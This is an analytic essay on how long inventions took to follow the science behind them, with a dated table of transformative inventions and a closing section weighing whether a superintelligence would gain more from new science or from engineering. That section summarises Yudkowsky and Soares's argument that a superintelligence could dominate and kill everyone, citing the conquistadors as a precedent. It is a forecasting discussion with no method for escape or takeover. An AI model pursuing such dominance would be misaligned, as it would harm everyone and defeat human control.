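CRISPR is part of an immune system that many bacteria use against viruses. An enzyme called Cas9 carries a short piece of RNA, finds DNA that matches it and cuts there. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could make Cas9 cut DNA at a chosen site by changing about 20 letters of the RNA. Earlier editing tools required engineering a new protein for each target, which was slow and expensive.

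Several groups had used the method to edit human cells by January 2013. Much as with X-rays, adoption was fast because the tools were already in place. Biologists could already order custom DNA and RNA, get genes into cells and read the results, so thousands of laboratories could try the method within weeks of reading about it.

Turning it into a medicine took another decade. Casgevy, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, was the first CRISPR therapy to win approval. Britain authorised it in November 2023, according to Bone (2026), in *MHRA extends approval for gene-editing therapy*, and FDA (2023) announced American approval on 8 December. A patient goes through several steps:

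1. Doctors collect stem cells from the patient's blood.
2. Technicians edit the cells so that their descendants make fetal haemoglobin, a form of the oxygen-carrying protein that people mostly stop making after birth.
3. The patient has intensive treatment to clear out the bone marrow.
4. Doctors infuse the edited cells, which settle in the marrow and start making blood.

Doctors have been replacing bone marrow since the 1950s, so much of the treatment is old. CRISPR made the cut easy, but knowing where to cut depended on a second recent discovery. In 2008 researchers found that a gene called BCL11A keeps fetal haemoglobin switched off. Casgevy disables a stretch of DNA that keeps this gene active in developing red blood cells.

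There is no good public total for what Casgevy cost to develop. One indication is that in 2021 Vertex, which sells it, paid its partner CRISPR Therapeutics $900 million upfront for a larger share of the programme. Vertex was paying for future profits rather than for research, but the sum is far more than the experiments of 2012 can have cost.

As of late 2026, regulators are extending Casgevy to younger patients. In the United States, the FDA lowered the minimum age from 12 to 2 on 1 July. The British regulator lowered its minimum to 5 in October (MHRA, 2026), and *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026) describes a deal that makes the treatment available to eligible children in England.

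The next step is to edit cells inside the body. Intellia's lonvo-z is a single infusion that switches off a gene in the liver to prevent the dangerous swelling of hereditary angioedema. *Intellia touts 'paradigm-shifting' phase 3 data for one-time HAE treatment* (Maddox, 2026) reports that it met its goals in a late-stage trial. *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports an 87% reduction in attacks, and the FDA should decide on approval by 10 March 2027.

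CRISPR has changed how biologists do research. It is harder to argue that it has already changed much of medicine, since the one approved therapy treats two blood disorders and requires a bone marrow transplant. Whether CRISPR counts as a transformative invention may depend on treatments like lonvo-z, which would be much easier to give to large numbers of people.

### What made the lags short

X-ray imaging and CRISPR had the shortest lags. Laboratories around the world already had the tools for both, and neither needed much money to reach a first working version. The atomic bomb needed factories that didn't exist, so it took years even with almost unlimited funds.

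An obvious use was probably necessary, but all five had one, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. Fleming suggested in 1929 that penicillin might treat infections, but he had no funder who believed him.

Money helped most once people knew what the problem was. After 1941 the penicillin researchers could look for better moulds, nutrients and tanks at the same time, so more staff meant faster progress. A larger budget might not have given Bell its transistor much sooner, because nobody knew to look for minority carriers until an experiment had gone wrong.

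These conditions don't guarantee a transformative invention. When physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, hundreds of laboratories could make them with ordinary furnaces. The uses were obvious, and governments paid for research almost immediately. Forty years later, these materials are in some magnets and power cables, but they haven't changed a large part of the economy. They are brittle ceramics, and turning them into long, cheap wires has been very difficult.

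The comparison of costs is also somewhat unfair to engineering. The Manhattan Project's bill includes its failures and duplicate plants, while the bill for fission covers only the team that succeeded. A fairer comparison would include all the physicists who were looking for something and didn't find fission. Suppose there were 10,000 physicists in the world in the 1930s, each costing $5,000 a year with equipment. Ten years of all their work would have cost

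$$10{,}000 \times \$5{,}000 \times 10 = \$500 \text{ million}$$

or about a quarter of the cost of the bomb. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion that engineering cost more.

For CRISPR, the scientific research could be counted as costing more than the development of a therapy. The National Institutes of Health alone spent about $30 billion in 2012, far more than any one therapy costs to develop. Only a tiny part of that went to research on bacterial immunity, but nobody could have known in advance which part would lead to a gene editor.

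## A dated count of transformative inventions

A few hand-picked examples, such as the steam engine for old science and the atomic bomb for new science, can't show how common each kind of invention is. That requires a list someone else compiled for another purpose and a single rule for dating everything on it. The count below is this reference's own. It is small and relies heavily on judgement, so the table also gives other defensible dates.

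### The two lists

The first list comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), in which the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar name 24 general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and make many other inventions possible. They wanted to explain long-run growth, not to settle where inventions come from. Fourteen of the technologies date from after 1700. This section's count leaves out three of these, the factory system, mass production and lean production, because they are ways of organising work.

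The second list comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that Will MacAskill co-wrote for the research group Forethought. It describes a thought experiment in which the progress of 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years, and names about 30 technologies from that century, including assault rifles and genetically modified crops.

Some of these entries don't belong in the count either:

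- Computers, the Internet and genetic engineering are on both lists, so they count once.
- Six entries on the Forethought list, including chemical weapons and synthetic fertiliser, first worked before 1925.
- Nanotechnology, rational drug design and high-yield crops have no agreed first version.
- Ten entries on the Forethought list are new versions or uses of something older, such as jet aircraft, mobile phones and social media.

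The last exclusion is the most questionable because it might remove exactly the inventions that needed no new science, so a later check restores the ten inventions it removed. Without them, 19 inventions remain, ten from the Lipsey list and nine found only on the Forethought list.

### The coding rule and the table

As before, the lag is the time between the newest phenomenon or theory that an invention needed and the invention's first working version. Better materials and cleverer designs don't count as new science.

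The last column gives the list each entry came from and, where possible, a source for at least one of its dates. The other dates are the ones usually given in histories of each technology.

| Invention | Newest science it needed | First working version | Lag (years) | Other possible lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engine | Pressure of the air, 1643 | 1712 | 69 | | Lipsey |
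| Railway | Force of high-pressure steam, 1681 | 1804 | 123 | | Lipsey |
| Iron steamship | Pressure of the air, 1643 | 1822 | 179 | | Lipsey |
| Internal combustion engine | Electromagnetic induction (for the spark), 1831 | 1860 | 29 | 83, if a simpler spark would do | Lipsey |
| Electric power | Electromagnetic induction, 1831 | 1867 | 36 | 1 or 51 | Lipsey; Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* |
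| Motor vehicle | Electromagnetic induction, 1831 | 1885 | 54 | | Lipsey |
| Aeroplane | Lift from a fixed wing, about 1810 | 1903 | 93 | 14, from Lilienthal's data | Lipsey |
| Radar | Radio waves, 1888 | 1935 | 47 | 16, to a ship detector of 1904 | Forethought; Mills and Mills |
| Penicillin | Its effect on bacteria, 1929 | 1941 | 12 | | Forethought; Gaynes |
| Atomic bomb | Nuclear fission, 1939 | 1945 | 6 | | Forethought; Mills and Mills |
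| Computer | Control of a current in a vacuum tube, 1907 | 1945 | 38 | 8 or 61 | Both; The Roots of Progress |
| Fracking | Pressure in fluids, 1663 | 1947 | 284 | 12, from rock splitting in oil wells | Forethought |
| Solar power | Voltage from light at a silicon junction, 1946 | 1954 | 8 | 115, from Becquerel | Forethought |
| Contraceptive pill | Progesterone stops ovulation, 1937 | 1956 | 19 | 35, from earlier animal work | Forethought |
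| Internet | Transistor effect, 1948 | 1969 | 21 | 5, from a theory of message networks | Both |
| Genetic engineering | Enzymes that cut DNA at chosen sequences, 1970 | 1973 | 3 | | Both |
| GPS | Optical pumping of atoms, 1950 | 1977 | 27 | | Forethought; Ashby |
| DNA fingerprinting | Highly variable stretches of human DNA, 1980 | 1984 | 4 | | Forethought |
| Deep learning | Training by backpropagation, 1986 | 2012 | 26 | 3, to a digit reader of 1989 | Forethought |

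Whether electric power counts as relying on new science depends on which version is treated as the first. Bekar and colleagues concede that a general-purpose technology rarely has one definitive date, and that their book put too much weight on the practical dynamo of 1867. A hand-cranked generator was working in 1832, a year after Michael Faraday discovered induction. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station, which Digital Tonto's *The 30 Years Rule* dates to 1882, came 51 years after the discovery. Electric power counts as new science at all three cut-offs if it is dated to the 1832 generator, and at none of them if it is dated to Pearl Street.

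The computer is also hard to date, because it is unclear which scientific advance to count from. The Roots of Progress suggests that after 1907 an electronic computer might have lacked only a key insight. If that insight was Shannon's algebra of circuits, a new theory was necessary and the lag is eight years. But the engineers who built ENIAC, the American machine of 1945, seem unlikely to have needed Shannon's proof, since they adapted counting circuits that physicists already used and the machine worked in decimal. If the right starting point is instead the vacuum tube's basic effect, a current from a hot filament, the lag is 61 years.

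### What share relied on new science

| Lag | Inventions | Share | Range if doubtful entries go the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 years | 4 of 19 | 21% | 16% to 42% |
| Under 20 years | 6 of 19 | 32% | 21% to 68% |
| Under 50 years | 13 of 19 | 68% | 47% to 79% |

About a third of these inventions relied on new science, and the median lag is 29 years. The ends of each range are unlikely, because they assume that every doubtful entry is wrong in the same direction. But nine of the 19 inventions could cross the 20-year line, and seven of those would then count as relying on new science, so the true share is more likely to be above 32% than below it.

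The list is also short. Even if these 19 entries were a random sample with accurate dates, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a lag under 20 years would run from about 15% to 54%.

Putting back the ten excluded technologies barely changes the share that relied on new science. On a quick reading, four of the ten did. Transistor radios came six years after the publication of the transistor effect, and the first electricity from a nuclear reactor came 12 years after scientists reported fission. Genetically modified plants came six years after biologists found that a soil bacterium inserts its own DNA into plants. Stealth aircraft used a theory of how edges scatter radio waves, which a Soviet physicist had published 15 years before the first test flight. That brings the total to 10 of 29, or 34%.

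Older studies mostly measured lags from a later starting point. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) reports that, in a US government commission's study of 20 innovations, an average of 19 years passed between technical feasibility and the start of commercial development, which then took another seven. Klein's *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977) reports that fewer than half of 20 major chemical innovations took under ten years from conception. If technical feasibility means roughly the first working version, the typical path from discovery to market took something like half a century, but this estimate is very crude because it adds averages from different samples.

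### Before and after 1870

None of the five inventions from before 1870 had a lag under 20 years, while six of the 14 later ones (43%) did. The median lag fell from 69 years to about 24. This could mean that technology came to depend on new science in the late nineteenth century, when companies began to set up research laboratories.

The count is weak evidence for this. If the six new-science inventions were scattered at random among the 19, the chance that none would land in the first five is

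$$\binom{14}{6}\Big/\binom{19}{6} = \frac{3{,}003}{27{,}132} \approx 11\%$$

A single omission could also change the result. Neither list includes the telegraph. Practical telegraphs appeared in Britain in 1837, 17 years after the discovery that an electric current deflects a compass needle, so the telegraph would count as a pre-1870 invention that relied on new science.

The share of inventions that relied on new science also differs at least as much between the two lists as between the two periods. Only one of the ten Lipsey entries (genetic engineering) relied on new science, compared with five of the nine that appear only on the Forethought list. Among the Lipsey entries from after 1870, the share is one in five. Much of the apparent change over time therefore comes from switching to a list with more weapons and medicines.

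### Military and medical inventions

Radar, the atomic bomb, GPS, penicillin and the contraceptive pill are the clearest military and medical inventions on the list. Three of these five (60%) relied on new science, compared with three of the other 14 (21%). But the US Army paid for ENIAC, and the Defense Department paid for the first version of the Internet. Counting both as military narrows the gap to 43% versus 25%.

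Medicine accounts for most of this gap, but biology as a whole stands out more clearly than medicine. All four biological inventions (penicillin, the pill, genetic engineering and DNA fingerprinting) had lags under 20 years, compared with only two of the other 15, the atomic bomb and solar power. This pattern emerged only after the coding, and the pill is a borderline case, so the pattern would deserve little weight by itself. But it agrees with Mansfield's survey, in which drug companies depended on recent academic research far more than other companies did.

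One plausible reason is that engineers could calculate a great deal from nineteenth-century mechanics and electromagnetism, while biologists in 1925 knew very little about how cells work. If so, the share of biological inventions that rely on new science should fall as biologists learn these basics.

### What the older science was waiting for

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a count that suggests inventors seldom ignored useful science for decades, even when an invention came long after the science behind it. The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and found that most could not. The aeroplane came 93 years after Cayley's work on lift, but nobody had a light enough engine until about 1880. Potter's earliest feasible date for powered flight is the late 1880s, only about 15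 years before the Wrights flew.

The exceptions include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, all of which people could have invented much earlier. An AI model could easily misjudge what was feasible in 1850, but correcting the most likely error would strengthen Potter's conclusion. The Roots of Progress points out that the lack of any minor part, material or manufacturing process can hold up an invention. If the model overlooked one, it would date feasibility too early and overestimate the delay.

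So even inventions based on known principles often had to wait for something new, usually a better component or material rather than a discovery. Someone with superb engineering ability might be able to supply the missing part, though making it might take a whole industry.

### What the lists leave out

Both lists, like the tracing studies, start from successes, so they can't show how often a discovery leads to anything. They also omit most of the ordinary parts that other inventions need. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asks why the book counts ships as general-purpose technologies but not the screw, the pulley or the ball bearing. Most of these parts use old principles, so including them would lower the share that relied on new science.

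The Lipsey list may also lean towards old science because a technology qualifies only once people use it throughout the economy. Spreading that far takes decades, and cheap, adaptable technologies are more likely to do it. Mokyr likes the book's distinction between inventions that are radical in their use, such as the printing press, and those built on entirely new principles. His examples of the second kind are mechanical clocks, hot-air balloons, smallpox vaccination and X-rays, none of which is on the list of 24.

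The Forethought list may have the opposite bias. Its entries were chosen as striking examples of a century's progress, and such examples are probably more likely to have a famous discovery behind them.

Experts also disagree about what belongs on such lists. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, complains that economists keep finding more general-purpose technologies, which suggests that the criteria don't pick out a clear group. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, compared three lists of basic innovations, with 133, 158 and 170 entries. The two lists that were compiled independently of each other overlapped only modestly. The lists also often dated the same innovation a few years apart, which can change which side of a 10-year cut-off it falls on.

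Kleinknecht tried to reduce the influence of compilers' "personal whims and preferences" by counting an innovation once for every list it appeared on. Doing the same here counts the computer, the Internet and genetic engineering twice, and the result is 7 out of 22, still 32%.

### Funk's count of successful start-ups

Jeffrey Funk, who studies how technologies become commercial products, reached a much lower figure in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017). He took 143 private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each, most of them founded between 2002 and 2012, and counted the scientific and engineering papers their patents cited. Only eight companies, or 6%, cited more than ten different papers. Biology was again the exception, as six of those eight worked in biotechnology or bioelectronics.

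Funk uses the result to judge American innovation, but his sample includes start-ups from around the world. Of the 143 companies, 119 offered Internet-related services. He argues that most of them became possible because chips, displays and Internet connections had steadily become better and cheaper. A clothing website, for example, needed connections fast enough to load good photographs.

The 6% and the 32% are compatible because they measure different things. Funk counted companies, and hundreds of companies can build on a single invention like the Internet. He also acknowledges that advances in science were indirectly necessary because they made better chips, lasers and batteries possible. A billion-dollar valuation doesn't make a product transformative, and start-ups are a poor sample of industries like drugs and semiconductors, where large established companies do much of the development.

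Funk's other test avoids counting only successes. He looked up sales of the 40 breakthrough technologies that MIT Technology Review predicted between 2001 and 2005, most of which came out of scientific research, and found figures for 33. Four had annual sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. Eight technologies that the magazine hadn't picked, including smartphones and cloud computing, had also passed $10 billion.

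These results suggest that new science is unlikely to succeed commercially within 10 to 15 years. That period is shorter than the lag for most of the inventions in the table, and it also has to include the time needed to build a market. One of the magazine's predictions was RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Biologists had described it in 1998, but the first drug to use it wasn't approved until 2018, the year after Funk published his count.

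## Whether a superintelligence would gain more from new science or from engineering

About a third of the inventions in the dated count relied on new science, and the median lag was 29 years. People made all of these inventions, so a superintelligence might not follow the same pattern. Some forecasters expect it to gain most from effects nobody has discovered yet. Others think it could do nearly everything important with known physics and much better engineering. A third group thinks experiments, factories and human institutions would hold it back whichever route it took.

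### The case for new science

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They expect much of its power to come from technology that people can't currently foresee. In "Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis," from *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing the inventions of the next hundred years.

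*Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with an air conditioner. Someone from the 10th century could suggest ways to cool a house, such as diverting a stream through it. But they wouldn't expect an air conditioner to work even if they saw the blueprint, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. A superintelligence's plans might look just as pointless to us.

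The main argument for expecting gains from new science is that earlier generations were wrong whenever they thought they had the complete laws of nature, and we are unlikely to be the first to have them. The main counterargument is that some fields are well understood. For example, chemists know enough to be confident that even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

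The air conditioner doesn't show that a superintelligence's advantage would come from new science, though. Willis Carrier built the first modern one in 1902 using known principles, about 150 years after William Cullen showed that a liquid boiling at low pressure absorbs heat. It would baffle someone from the 10th century because of everything people learned between then and 1902, so a plan can be incomprehensible to an observer even if its inventor discovered no new science.

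Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to think very fast. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and a neuron fires at most about 100 times. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* assumes that matching one firing takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, which gives a speed advantage of

$$\frac{10^9}{1{,}000 \times 100} = 10{,}000$$

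This is an estimate of what the hardware allows, not a forecast for any particular system. The same page cites the Spanish conquistadors, who turned a modest lead in science, technology and planning into dominance. They are a better example of gains from engineering than from new science, because steel, horses and ocean-going ships were all old by 1519. Smallpox and local allies also helped them a lot.

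### What a mind could learn from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* contains his most extreme claim about how little data a superintelligence would need. In the story, aliens send Earth a picture by making stars flicker, one bit per second for a month and a half. People have ten years to think before the next picture arrives, and they soon work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might think Newton's theory more likely.

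Yudkowsky's argument is about information. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one theory from a million. A webcam frame contains millions of bits. But he acknowledges that a bit helps only if its value would differ between theories.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim in a 2023 post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the distance is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) On video, the apples fall side by side. To explain this by attraction between masses,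 a viewer who had never heard of the Earth would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. It would be simpler to assume that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Relativity would be even harder to see. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of

$$\frac{GM}{Rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

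Over a one-metre fall, this comes to less than a nanometre, about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. A viewer who also had to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video couldn't isolate even that.

The spaceship explanation helps Yudkowsky a little. Einstein started from much the same thought, that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. So a very good reasoner might well put something like general relativity on its list of hypotheses, which is all the passage literally claims. titotal replies that a hypothesis matters only if someone can use it to achieve things. This seems right for inventions, since nobody can design a device around one theory on a list of millions.

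titotal also accepts that an AI could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experiments. A real superintelligence would start with all the published results, not three frames of video, so the practical question is how many undiscovered phenomena are already hidden in existing data. There has been at least one important case. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that Enrico Fermi's strange results with uranium might mean the nucleus had broken into large pieces. Almost nobody took this seriously, and physicists didn't recognise fission for another four years. A better reader of the 1934 literature could plausibly have saved most of that time.

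### How far thinking can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a superintelligence could do without experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast would shorten the trip only to 1.2 hours, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

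They argue that a fast thinker could shorten the hour in the shop too. Sometimes it could find the answer in old data, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many unreliable tests at once, or combine several questions in one messy experiment and do the extra analysis to separate the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Designers of space probes check everything in advance and pack in as many instruments as they can, while software engineers try things and fix what breaks.

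Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. They say this eight-year wait held nothing up, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But the wait was eight years only if you count from 1911, when Einstein published an estimate of how much the Sun bends starlight. That estimate was half the correct value, and he fixed it in 1915 by completing the theory. Thinking did correct the mistake, but anyone who had relied on his reasoning before 1915 would have been wrong by a factor of two.

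The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, after researchers with better methods mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years. The later methods were much faster, but the whole project was only about 15% faster than planned, perhaps because the planners had already allowed for better methods.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineering position owes a lot to Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology. He argues that a scientist wants the one theory that fits all the observations, and a single contrary result can refute it. An engineer, by contrast, needs only one design that works, out of what may be thousands, and can leave a margin for anything uncertain. So an engineer can sometimes be confident that a device will work even if the science behind it is incomplete.

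Exploratory engineering applies this approach to devices that nobody can build yet:

1. Choose something the device should do.
2. Pick a structure simple enough to analyse with well-tested theory, even if a more complicated one would be better.
3. Calculate how well it would perform, using pessimistic assumptions and wide safety margins.
4. Conclude only that something at least this good is physically possible.

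For example, Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes computers made of sliding diamond rods. He chose rods because they were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale, not because they would make the best computer. In 1998 Robert Freitas used the same approach to design an artificial red blood cell, which nobody has built. It was a diamond or corundum sphere one micron across. He calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and planned to fill it to only 1,000. At that pressure it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours.

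Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends exploratory engineering with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one left the atmosphere. He used an equation that relates the change in a rocket's speed $\Delta v$ to the speed of its exhaust $v_e$ and its mass with and without fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_{\text{full}}}{m_{\text{empty}}}$$

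Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. A gunpowder rocket's exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so to escape, the rocket would need to weigh about 73,000 times as much full as empty. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach about 4.4 kilometres per second, the ratio falls to about 13. This calculation let Tsiolkovsky pick the right kind of fuel decades before anyone could build the engine.

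The other success Epoch AI cites is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal that three satellites above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone calls around the world. Clarke was about 19 years early. He could work out from Newton's laws that a satellite at a height of 36,000 kilometres circles the Earth once a day, so it appears motionless from the ground.

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were right about what physics allowed but much less accurate about the details. The first rocket to reach space burned alcohol, and the first successful flight with a hydrogen engine came in 1963. Tsiolkovsky's argument against gunpowder doesn't apply to all solid fuels, since an American rocket using only solid fuel put a satellite in orbit in 1961. Clarke imagined crewed space stations, partly because the vacuum tubes of 1945 needed frequent replacement. The transistor, which came from new science, later allowed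 satellites to work unattended.

Richard Feynman was similarly good at lower bounds. In 1959 he calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube 0.127 millimetres wide, at 100 atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a modern memory card and say engineers have come within a factor of about a thousand of that density. Their figures imply a factor of about 6,000, but Feynman was still much closer than anyone who doubted that computers could shrink.

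Epoch AI warns that it selected its examples to make a point, and that a full list of attempts might look far worse. Such a list would include nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961. Nothing in physics ruled them out, but shielding the crew made them very heavy and a crash could spread radioactive material, so the government cancelled the project.

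Damon Binder's minimal solar power system is the closest thing Epoch AI could find to an exploratory design that explicitly assumes advanced AI. Binder assumes abundant robot labour and finds that the system could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year.

The design uses no new science, but it has to be much cheaper to make, in energy, than today's panels. If a panel takes a time $T$ to generate the energy used to make it, and the system puts all its output into making more panels, the shortest possible doubling time is

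$$T \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,T$$

Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, which would limit doubling to about once every eight months. Doubling every four weeks would require cutting that year to about six weeks. A stripped-down design may be able to do this, but it would take better engineering as well as more robots.

### What intelligence can't speed up

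Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argues that more intelligence would help enormously but would run into limits. He runs the AI company Anthropic and used to be a biologist. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Five things would still limit what it could do:

- The outside world runs at its own speed, and cells grow only so fast.
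- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws and habits slow things down, as with clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei guesses that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers usually have to repeat and revise them. But he expects the other limits to loosen as the AI invents better tools and methods. For example, many clinical trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug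 with three times the effect would need about a ninth as many.

Despite these limits, Amodei is fairly close to Yudkowsky and Soares on the value of new science. He thinks major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that enough talented researchers could make them ten times as often. One of his reasons is that some of these discoveries could have come much earlier. He says people had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

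The history of CRISPR gives Amodei less support than this suggests. Researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody proposed that they were part of an immune system until 2005. The clue was that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, and biologists couldn't find many matches until they had sequenced enough viruses. So a good part of those 25 years was spent waiting for data, which is on Amodei's own list of limits.

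His latest essays don't revise the estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer and could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He now counts those years from the present, whereas in 2024 he counted them from the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he adds that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another. Faster AI hasn't led him to predict much faster cures, as one would expect if he still thinks experiments limit the pace of progress.

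The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point instead to the time inventions take to come into use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the Internet, which took decades to change the world. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, its use in products, early adoption, and the changes people then make to how they work. Faster research speeds up only some of these stages. If a technology takes 20 years to develop and another 20 to spread, eliminating the development time only halves the total.

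Kapoor and Narayanan don't predict that AI will stop improving. Interest in their essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that new converts might have misunderstood it. So the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't by itself refute their view. In June 2026, they still described AI as transformative but normal technology.

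Their argument is strong for products that millions of people have to choose, pay for and learn to use, but much weaker for something that one government or one AI could build and use alone. The atomic bomb, for example, didn't need any customers, and it changed warfare six years after the discovery of fission.

### A simple model of the speedup

All three positions fit into a simple model. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on trials, meaning experiments, tests and prototypes. A superintelligence thinks $s$ times faster and needs $k$ times fewer trials. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

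$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{f}{s} + \dfrac{1-f}{k}}$$

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. With thinking 100 times faster, the results are:

| Share of time spent thinking | Same number of trials | 5 times fewer | 25 times fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 9.5 | 40 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 15 | 53 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 34 | 77 |

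Once thinking is fast, making it faster hardly matters. In the 50% row with five times fewer trials, thinking 10,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster would raise the overall speedup only from 9.5 to 10. Even instant thinking would give a speedup of only $k/(1-f)$. Better thinking can still help a great deal, but mainly by reducing the number of trials needed, which raises $k$.

The best evidence on $f$ comes from biomedical research. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months were biological waiting time that nothing could shorten. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster made the project about 3 times faster. Also making the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times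 faster raised the speedup to 10. Without the three months of waiting, the speedup would have been 50.

They also asked eight senior researchers about their own projects. Nearly all of them thought the assumed speedups for designing and running experiments were too high. The projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks, but that share probably overstates how much of research is thinking, because it includes the publication process. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. A superintelligence could skip most of that wait by not publishing.

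Other recent papers differ mainly in what they treat as the bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also limits the speedup to about tenfold, but from the opposite assumption. It treats 90% of scientific labour as routine work that AI could speed up, and the other 10% as a chain of insights that more workers can't shorten. That limit is reasonable for many copies of an ordinary thinker, but it wouldn't apply to a mind that has each insight faster. Since both assumptions lead to roughly Amodei's estimate, we can infer little from his number about what the bottleneck is.

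*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers could rise 18-fold in about 15 months. The paper notes that this speeds up only the cognitive part of research. If trials take up half of a project's time and their number stays the same, thinking 18 times faster would make the whole project only 1.9 times faster. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does all computer-based scientific work better than people, and concludes that the speed of research would then depend on physical evidence, validation and the choice of what to study. It makes an exception for mathematics, which can be done entirely on a computer.

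*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic. It allows for physical experiments by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would need ten times more cognitive effort than it otherwise would. This works only if extra thinking can replace trials. For a tenfold speedup with unlimited thinking, the model requires

$$k \geq 10(1-f)$$

So if half of the work is trials, the AI has to cut them at least fivefold. That seems achievable in some fields, but computing power alone doesn't guarantee it.

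### Discovery and design

The value of $k$ may be high for design, because a designer can calculate what known physics implies, and lower for discoveries that nobody expects. But it may also be high for some discoveries, because they too could be calculated from known physics. When Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch heard about Hahn and Strassmann's result, they explained it within days by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid, a model that physicists already had. In principle, someone could have used that model to predict fission before anyone saw it.

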